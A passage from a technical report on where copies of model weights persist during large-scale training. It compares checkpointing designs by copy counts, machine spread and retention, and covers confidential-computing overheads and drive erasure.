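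The cloud provider could not read a checkpoint staged inside such a virtual machine, but the training program, a checkpointing service in the same virtual machine and an administrator who can log in there still could. A copy uploaded to a bucket loses this protection unless the software encrypts it first.

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the cost on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each job with and without the protection and changed nothing else:

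- Training cost 10 to 13 percent, with two models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypting the data that GPUs exchange.
- Running a finished model cost about 1 to 3 percent when they configured the software well, and 30 to 40 percent with some standard settings.
- Each GPU lost 700 MB of memory, and its arithmetic was no slower.

Copying from GPU to host memory was limited to about 10 GB per second for each GPU, because a single CPU core does the encryption and extra threads did not help. At that speed, staging in GEMINI's main test would take about 1.9 seconds, since each GPU would have to copy its own 9.4 GB shard and its partner's. That is easy to overlap with a 62-second step, but harder when steps take two or three seconds.

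An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), also found that encrypting transfers between GPUs was the bottleneck. It emulated the protection for several GPUs, and the emulation matched a real H100 to within 1.3 percent on average for language models and 16 percent for image models.

Neither result shows how much confidential computing would slow a large training run, in which machines exchange data at every step. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, and they expect confidential computing to make this communication harder. They also assumed the technology is secure and tested only its speed.

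For now, availability is a bigger obstacle than speed, at least on Google Cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, its confidential virtual machines can't use TPUs, and confidential machines with GPUs can't form a cluster for a job that spans several machines. Each machine can have only one H100, according to *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes*. The large jobs that Multi-Tier Checkpointing serves therefore can't use this protection.

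NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to do so. In January 2026, CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported that partners would start offering it in the second half of the year. A run on thousands of GPUs would still need protection for the traffic between racks, including any peer copies sent from one rack to another.

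### After a crash or a power cut

The table shows what happens to checkpoint data on one machine. The drive column follows AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*, which covers the local drives of Amazon's rented machines.

| Event | Training process's own memory | RAM disk | Local drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training process crashes | released | kept | kept |
| The machine restarts | lost | lost | kept |
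| The power fails | lost | lost | kept, and readable after a restart |
| AWS recovers the machine automatically | lost | lost | not kept |
| The customer stops or terminates the machine | lost | lost | erased |

Files in the bucket survive all five events.

When a process crashes, the operating system takes back its memory. The old values may remain there until Linux clears them, which it does before another program can use the memory. Ordinary programs can't read them in the meantime. Amazon's memory service runs separately from the training process, so its copies should survive the crash, as they must for training to recover from memory.

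Linux can also use a tool called kdump to save the contents of memory to a file when the operating system itself crashes. Depending on kdump's settings, the file may include part of a checkpoint, and it remains on disk after the memory is gone. Google's confidential machines do not support kdump if they use TDX or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. On other machines, an operator who counts copies should check where crash files go and who can read them.

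### After a standby takes over

When a machine has one bad GPU and a standby replaces it, the old machine's host memory, RAM disk and local drives can all still hold its shard. This partial copy is then on a machine that has left the run and may soon go to a repair team.

Several such machines can together hold a full copy of the model. For example, when ByteRobust removes a suspect pipeline, its eight machines might hold a whole replica. The weights would then stay in those machines' memory until someone restarted them, and longer on any local drives. Wan, Liu and colleagues do not describe how ByteDance clears machines after removing them.

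Restarting a suspect machine would clear the copies in its memory, but engineers may need to examine that memory first to find the fault. A restart would not remove files on the machine's drives, so those need to be handled separately.

### After a job ends

Google's RAM disk outlasts the job, and the Replicator restarts and cleans it up only after the next job has opened the disk and written its configuration file there. If two teams use the same cluster, the second team's job might briefly be able to read a shard from the first team's model. Google Cloud advises waiting for the clean-up so that the new job doesn't encounter old files, but doesn't discuss who can read those files in the meantime.

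An administrator can remove the RAM disks between jobs to avoid leaving one job's checkpoints available to the next, but Google's guide does not specify whether anything overwrites the memory first.

AWS is less specific about its own memory tier. Its guides do not explain when the service clears a finished job's checkpoints from memory, or whether the next job could read them. Administrators can turn the service off for a whole cluster through a setting in *ClusterTieredStorageConfig*.

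### After a machine goes back to the provider

When a customer stops or terminates a machine, AWS cryptographically erases its local drives. The hardware module destroys the key, so no one can decrypt the data left on them. AWS also promises to zero the machine's host memory before another virtual machine can use it. AWS makes no separate promise about GPU memory in its documentation of drives and encryption.

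Some copies can remain after the machine is terminated. Amazon also offers network drives, called EBS volumes, which look like local drives but are stored elsewhere. AWS deletes the volume that holds the operating system when the machine is terminated, unless the customer has changed that setting. Data on other volumes stays until someone deletes them. AWS then overwrites the physical storage before giving it to a new volume. If an administrator makes a machine image of the kind stored in S3, the contents of the local drives, including any checkpoints, also go into the bucket.

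A company that owns its machines has to do the erasing itself. NIST, the US standards agency, published the current US guidance, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, in September 2025. According to NIST, this version leaves most technical methods to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883, but expands the advice on cryptographic erase.

The public draft that Chandramouli and Hibbard released two months earlier explains why. It advises organisations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents without power, which puts local drives ahead of host memory. It also warns against relying on overwriting to erase solid-state drives, which move data around internally and keep spare cells that ordinary software can't reach. Old shards can therefore survive even after a program has filled the whole drive with zeros. A broken drive may not accept commands, so destroying it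 may be the only option. The draft treats a drive returned under warranty as outside the company's control.

Cryptographic erase avoids these problems only if the drive has encrypted the data from the start and the owner destroys every copy of the key, including backups. Amazon's local drives appear to meet both conditions, since encryption is always on and the key exists only in the hardware module.

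According to the draft, cryptographic erase may be the only workable method for cloud storage, because customers can't reach the physical drives. To erase a run's backups this way, an operator would have to encrypt them with a key it controls, preferably a different one for each run. Destroying that key would make every backup of the run unreadable at once, including any that the storage system had replicated or moved to slower disks. Checkpoints that evaluation or post-training jobs had already downloaded and decrypted would still be readable.

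## How many copies does each design leave, on which machines and for how long?

These systems were tested on clusters of very different sizes, so their copy counts can't be compared directly. Applying every design to the same hypothetical training run makes the counts comparable.

### The example run

The run trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 128 machines with eight GPUs each. With tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs in a machine and pipeline parallelism across four machines, one replica of the model fills four machines, and the run trains 32 replicas. ZeRO's first stage divides the optimizer state among them. At 14 bytes per parameter, the sizes are:

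- 16-bit weights: 2 × 70 billion = 140 GB
- Optimizer state: 12 × 70 billion = 840 GB, including 280 GB of 32-bit weights
- Checkpoint: 140 + 840 = 980 GB, or about 7.7 GB per machine if the software spreads it evenly

In the launch post that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted, AWS uses a smaller figure of 521 GB for a Llama 3 70B checkpoint, or 560 GB in the decimal units used here. AWS assumes that the optimizer keeps its three values per parameter in 16 bits instead of 32. The smaller checkpoint would still contain a full set of weights.

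Even without checkpointing, GPU memory holds 32 full copies of the 16-bit weights, each split across four machines. It holds only one copy of the 32-bit weights, split across all 128 machines.

How long copies last depends on the save schedule. In this example, a step takes 10 seconds, because ByteDance's test of a 70-billion-parameter model implied about 4.5 seconds on twice as many GPUs. The Google, Amazon and NVIDIA systems save to a fast tier every 10 steps, or 100 seconds. GEMINI saves at every step, and TierCheck saves a full base checkpoint every 50 steps. All other saves, including those to remote storage, happen every half hour.

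### The formula

For any tier:

full copies = replicas × versions

versions ≈ residence time / save interval

"Replicas" here means copies of the same version within the tier, not the 32 replicas that are training. If a bucket receives a checkpoint every half hour and keeps each for a day, it holds 24 / 0.5 = 48 versions. A system that finishes writing a new version before deleting the old one briefly holds one more version than the formula gives.

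The result can be less than one. If a staged copy lasts one minute and the run saves every 30 minutes, the formula gives 0.03 versions, so a copy is present about 3 percent of the time.

### Copies in the cluster

PyTorch's ordinary asynchronous save puts the most copies in host memory because it stages all 32 sets before removing duplicates. Pasqualin and colleagues give the extra memory as the checkpoint size per rank times the number of ranks, which in this run is 5.2 GB × 1,024, or 5.3 TB. That is more than five times the size of the checkpoint that reaches storage. Four machines are enough to collect a full set, as in GPU memory.

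If the background work takes 67 seconds, as in PyTorch's faster configuration, the 32 copies would be in memory less than 4 percent of the time, an average of 1.2 copies at any moment. With a cached buffer, all 32 would stay in memory from one save to the next.

DataStates-LLM stages only one set, spread over all the machines. With a 7.7 GB buffer on each machine, the cluster would hold one full copy, and an intruder would need access to all 128 machines to collect it. But Maurya and colleagues gave each machine an 80 GB buffer. Their own 70-billion-parameter run put about 49 GB of the checkpoint on each of 20 machines, so the buffers had room for 1.6 versions. In the example run, the same buffers have room for about 10 versions. If the software never erases old data, the oldest version would be about five hours old.

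GEMINI with two replicas and two sets of buffers holds up to four full copies, which take up to 31 GB per machine. That is at most 5 percent of host memory on the eight-GPU machines that Wang and colleagues list, which have 624 GB to 2 TB. The weights can be collected from one machine in each pair, 64 in all. Over 30 days GEMINI would save nearly 260,000 versions, but each would last 10 to 20 seconds.

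The figure of four assumes that GEMINI would save only one of the 32 identical sets of 16-bit weights. Wang and colleagues tested GEMINI only with ZeRO's third stage and left other kinds of parallelism to future work.

When Google's service runs on GPUs with one peer, Google Cloud's recommended RAM disk comes to 51 GB per machine, enough for six full copies across the cluster. The disks would normally hold two copies, or 15 GB per machine, and up to four during a save. NVIDIA's local checkpoints also leave two to four copies if each shard has one replica on another machine and the ranks save no duplicates.

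Copies are hardest to count in Amazon's service. It stages checkpoints through PyTorch, so 32 sets of weights would probably exist briefly here too. Its own memory store would then hold at least two copies of each version.

AWS does not publish a default retention policy for its memory tier, so the number of versions the tier keeps is unknown. On a machine with 2 TB of memory, the minimum allocation of 20 percent is 400 GB, enough for 52 shards. With two replicas of each shard, the tier could hold 26 versions, or 43 minutes of training. It could therefore hold anywhere from two to 52 full copies, or more with a larger allocation.

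TierCheck's one to three full copies and the compressed gradients would together take up 7.7 to 31 GB per machine, according to Han and colleagues' measurements. Each base checkpoint stays on the machine for a little over eight minutes, until the next one has reached remote storage.

Amazon's checkpointless training needs the whole optimizer state in more than one group of machines, according to AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training*. It would therefore not work with the example's layout. Giving every replica its own optimizer state would add about 25 GB to each GPU. GPU memory would still hold 32 full copies, but each would include the 32-bit weights. Customers can't combine this method with Amazon's tiered checkpointing, according to AWS's *Special considerations*, so a run would have copies from only one of the two systems.

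### Copies outside the cluster

A backup every half hour adds 48 full copies a day to the bucket, or 47 TB. Without a deletion rule, the bucket would hold 1,440 copies after 30 days, or 1.4 PB. ByteDance's storage would hold the same amount if it saved at the same interval.

After two hours the bucket holds more copies than GEMINI's four, and after 16 hours it holds more than the 32 in GPU memory. It holds an average of about 720 copies over the 30 days.

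Most of these copies are less valuable because they come from earlier in training, when the model was less capable. Only 144 date from the last three days. But the bucket always contains a recent version, and it keeps the final one after the cluster starts another job.

Each evaluation download that Wan and colleagues describe adds a small, easily overlooked copy of the weights. The 140 GB of 16-bit weights fits on one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs, while a full set in the training cluster's GPU memory always spans at least four machines. If every half-hourly checkpoint went through a 30-minute evaluation, one such copy would always exist.

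### The designs compared

In the table, D marks figures the developers document, C marks figures calculated from their descriptions and the example, and A marks figures that depend on a further assumption. "Fewest machines" is the smallest number of machines that together hold all the weights in that tier.

| Tier and design | Full copies | Fewest machines | How long a version stays |
|---|---|---|---|
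| GPU memory, live weights | 32 (C) | 4 (C) | one step (C) |
| Host memory, PyTorch's ordinary call | 32 (C) | 4 (C) | about 1 minute (A) |
| Host memory, PyTorch with a cached buffer | 32 (C) | 4 (C) | 30 minutes (C) |
| Host memory, ByteCheckpoint | 1–2 during a save (C) | 128 (C) | at least a few seconds (A) |
| Host memory, DataStates-LLM with a 7.7 GB buffer | 1 (C) | 128 (C) | 30 minutes (C) |
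| Host memory, DataStates-LLM with an 80 GB buffer | up to 10 (A) | 128 (C) | about 5 hours (A) |
| Host memory, GEMINI with two replicas | up to 4 (A) | 64 (C) | 10–20 seconds (C) |
| Host memory, TierCheck | 1–3 (C) | 64 (C) | just over 8 minutes (C) |
| Host memory, Amazon's store | 2 or more (A) | 64 or fewer (A) | set by the customer (D) |
| RAM disk, Google with one peer | 2, up to 4 during a save (C) | 64 (C) | about 100 seconds (C) |
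| Local drive, NVIDIA with one peer | 2, up to 4 during a save (C) | 64 (C) | about 100 seconds; the last one outlasts the job (C) |
| Remote storage, TierCheck | 1, briefly 2 (D) | one storage account | just over 8 minutes (C) |
| Google's bucket, no deletion rule | 1,440 after 30 days (C) | one storage account | until the customer deletes it (D) |
| ByteDance's HDFS | 1,440 after 30 days (A) | one storage account | kept permanently (D) |
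| Evaluation machine | 1 per job (C) | 1 (C) | length of the job (A) |

The table omits Checkmate, which does not yet support ZeRO, and the physical replicas inside HDFS or a bucket.

The designs rank differently by number of copies than by number of machines. GEMINI leaves fewer copies than DataStates-LLM with an 80 GB buffer, but an intruder could collect GEMINI's copies from half as many machines. PyTorch's ordinary call leaves 32 copies for about a minute, while DataStates-LLM with a small buffer leaves one copy all the time.

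### First-group and balanced saving

Several rows assume balanced saving, where the replicas divide the 16-bit weights among themselves. With first-group saving, only one replica saves them:

| | First-group saving | Balanced saving |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that save 16-bit weights | 4 | 128 |
| Data saved by each of those machines | 41.6 GB | 7.7 GB |
| Data saved by each other machine | 6.6 GB | none left over |
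| Full copies per save | 1 | 1 |
| Fewest machines with all the weights | 4 | 128 |

The optimizer state accounts for 6.6 GB on every machine in both cases. Under first-group saving, the four busiest machines write more than five times as much as any machine does under balanced saving. If the speed of individual machines limits the save, data also stays in transit on those four about five times as long.

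The wider spread protects only against an intruder who can reach the saved files but not GPU memory, for example on a RAM disk or a drive in a machine that has left the run.

Peer replication makes the difference larger. Suppose the four machines of the first replica form two pairs and each machine keeps a copy of its partner's shard. Two machines, one from each pair, would then hold all the weights, compared with four in GPU memory. With balanced saving, the smallest group that holds all the weights has 64 machines. An operator who uses first-group saving could keep the number at four by pairing machines that hold the same part of the model in different replicas.

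First-group saving also wastes reserved memory in Google's service. The configuration in Google Cloud's guide sets one RAM-disk size for all the machines it covers, so every disk would have to fit the biggest shard. Each of the 128 machines would reserve 274 GB (6.6 times 41.6 GB), although only four would need it.

The same choice arises when a run restarts. NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide* describes a parallel-loading setting with which the job reads the checkpoint from storage once and the GPUs exchange the pieces. Without it, the job reads the weights once for each data-parallel replica, which in the example means 32 reads and 4.5 TB instead of one read and 140 GB. If the data passes through host memory on its way to the GPUs, a restart with the setting off briefly puts up to 32 more sets of weights there.

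### What changes the ranking

#### The number of replicas

With more training replicas, each machine saves a smaller share of the checkpoint. The effect on the number of copies depends on the design:

| Full copies | 8 replicas, 32 machines | 32 replicas, 128 machines | 128 replicas, 512 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| PyTorch's staged copies | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| DataStates-LLM, 80 GB buffer | 2 | 10 | 41 |
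| GEMINI | up to 4 | up to 4 | up to 4 |
| Bucket after 30 days | 1,440 | 1,440 | 1,440 |

In GPU memory, four machines together hold a full set of weights, however many training replicas there are. With GEMINI, the minimum number of machines needed to hold all the weights rises from 16 to 64 to 256 as replicas are added. Adding replicas therefore spreads GEMINI's copies over more machines without creating more copies.

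Adding checkpoint replicas has the opposite effect. If GEMINI kept three replicas instead of two, the example would have up to six full copies, and 43 machines would be enough to collect a full copy. Each machine would need 46 GB of host memory instead of 31 GB.

The number of copies also depends on the type of parallelism. If ZeRO's third stage divided the weights over all 1,024 GPUs, as in GEMINI's test, GPU memory would hold one full set on 128 machines instead of 32 sets on four machines each. PyTorch would then stage one set instead of 32. GEMINI's 64 machines would be the smallest group in the cluster storing all the weights, so its copies would be easier to collect than the live weights, which would be spread over all 128.

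Smaller checkpoints increase the number of versions kept only in designs that fill a fixed amount of memory. At AWS's 8 bytes per parameter, an 80 GB DataStates-LLM buffer would have room for 18 versions instead of 10. GEMINI would still keep two versions but use less memory.

#### The save interval

Saving more often to a tier that overwrites old versions does not add copies. If Google's service saved every 10 seconds instead of every 100, each version would last a tenth as long, and the RAM disks would still hold two to four full copies. In a bucket without a deletion rule, the number of copies rises in proportion to how often the job saves.

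AWS's examples save to S3 every 50 steps in its setup guide and every 200 in its library documentation, and the reposted launch post suggests every 100. The three-hour interval in the last row comes from the training of BLOOM. Wang and colleagues say operators choose such long intervals to limit the storage they need.

| Interval between remote saves | Copies after one day | Copies after 30 days | Storage after 30 days | Time to exceed the 32 copies in GPU memory |
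|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps (8 minutes) | 173 | 5,184 | 5.1 PB | 4.4 hours |
| 100 steps (17 minutes) | 86 | 2,592 | 2.5 PB | 8.9 hours |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 1,440 | 1.4 PB | 16 hours |
| 200 steps (33 minutes) | 43 | 1,296 | 1.3 PB | 17.8 hours |
| 3 hours | 8 | 240 | 0.24 PB | 4 days |

Even at the longest interval, the bucket holds more full copies than any other tier after 30 days.

#### Retention

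A deletion rule has a much larger effect than the interval. With half-hourly backups, the bucket would hold:

- 1,440 full copies after 30 days if nobody deleted any
- fewer than 40 with the hourly, daily and weekly schedule in Google's guide
- 32 if the rule deleted each backup after 16 hours, the same number as in GPU memory
- four if it deleted each one after two hours, the same as GEMINI's maximum

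TierCheck keeps even less in remote storage, with only one or two bases there at a time. In Han and colleagues' test with a 20-billion-parameter model, remote storage use peaked at 570 GiB, including the compressed gradients, which is 2.5 times the size of a base. At the same ratio, the example run would use about 2.5 TB, compared with 1.4 PB if nothing were deleted.

If a problem began an hour ago, a system that keeps only the last eight minutes of checkpoints can't restore one from before it started. Maurya and colleagues note that sudden rises in a model's error are hard to predict and that operators usually fix them by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Researchers also use old checkpoints to study how a model developed. A schedule that keeps fewer checkpoints as they get older would serve both purposes and still remove more than 97 percent of the copies.
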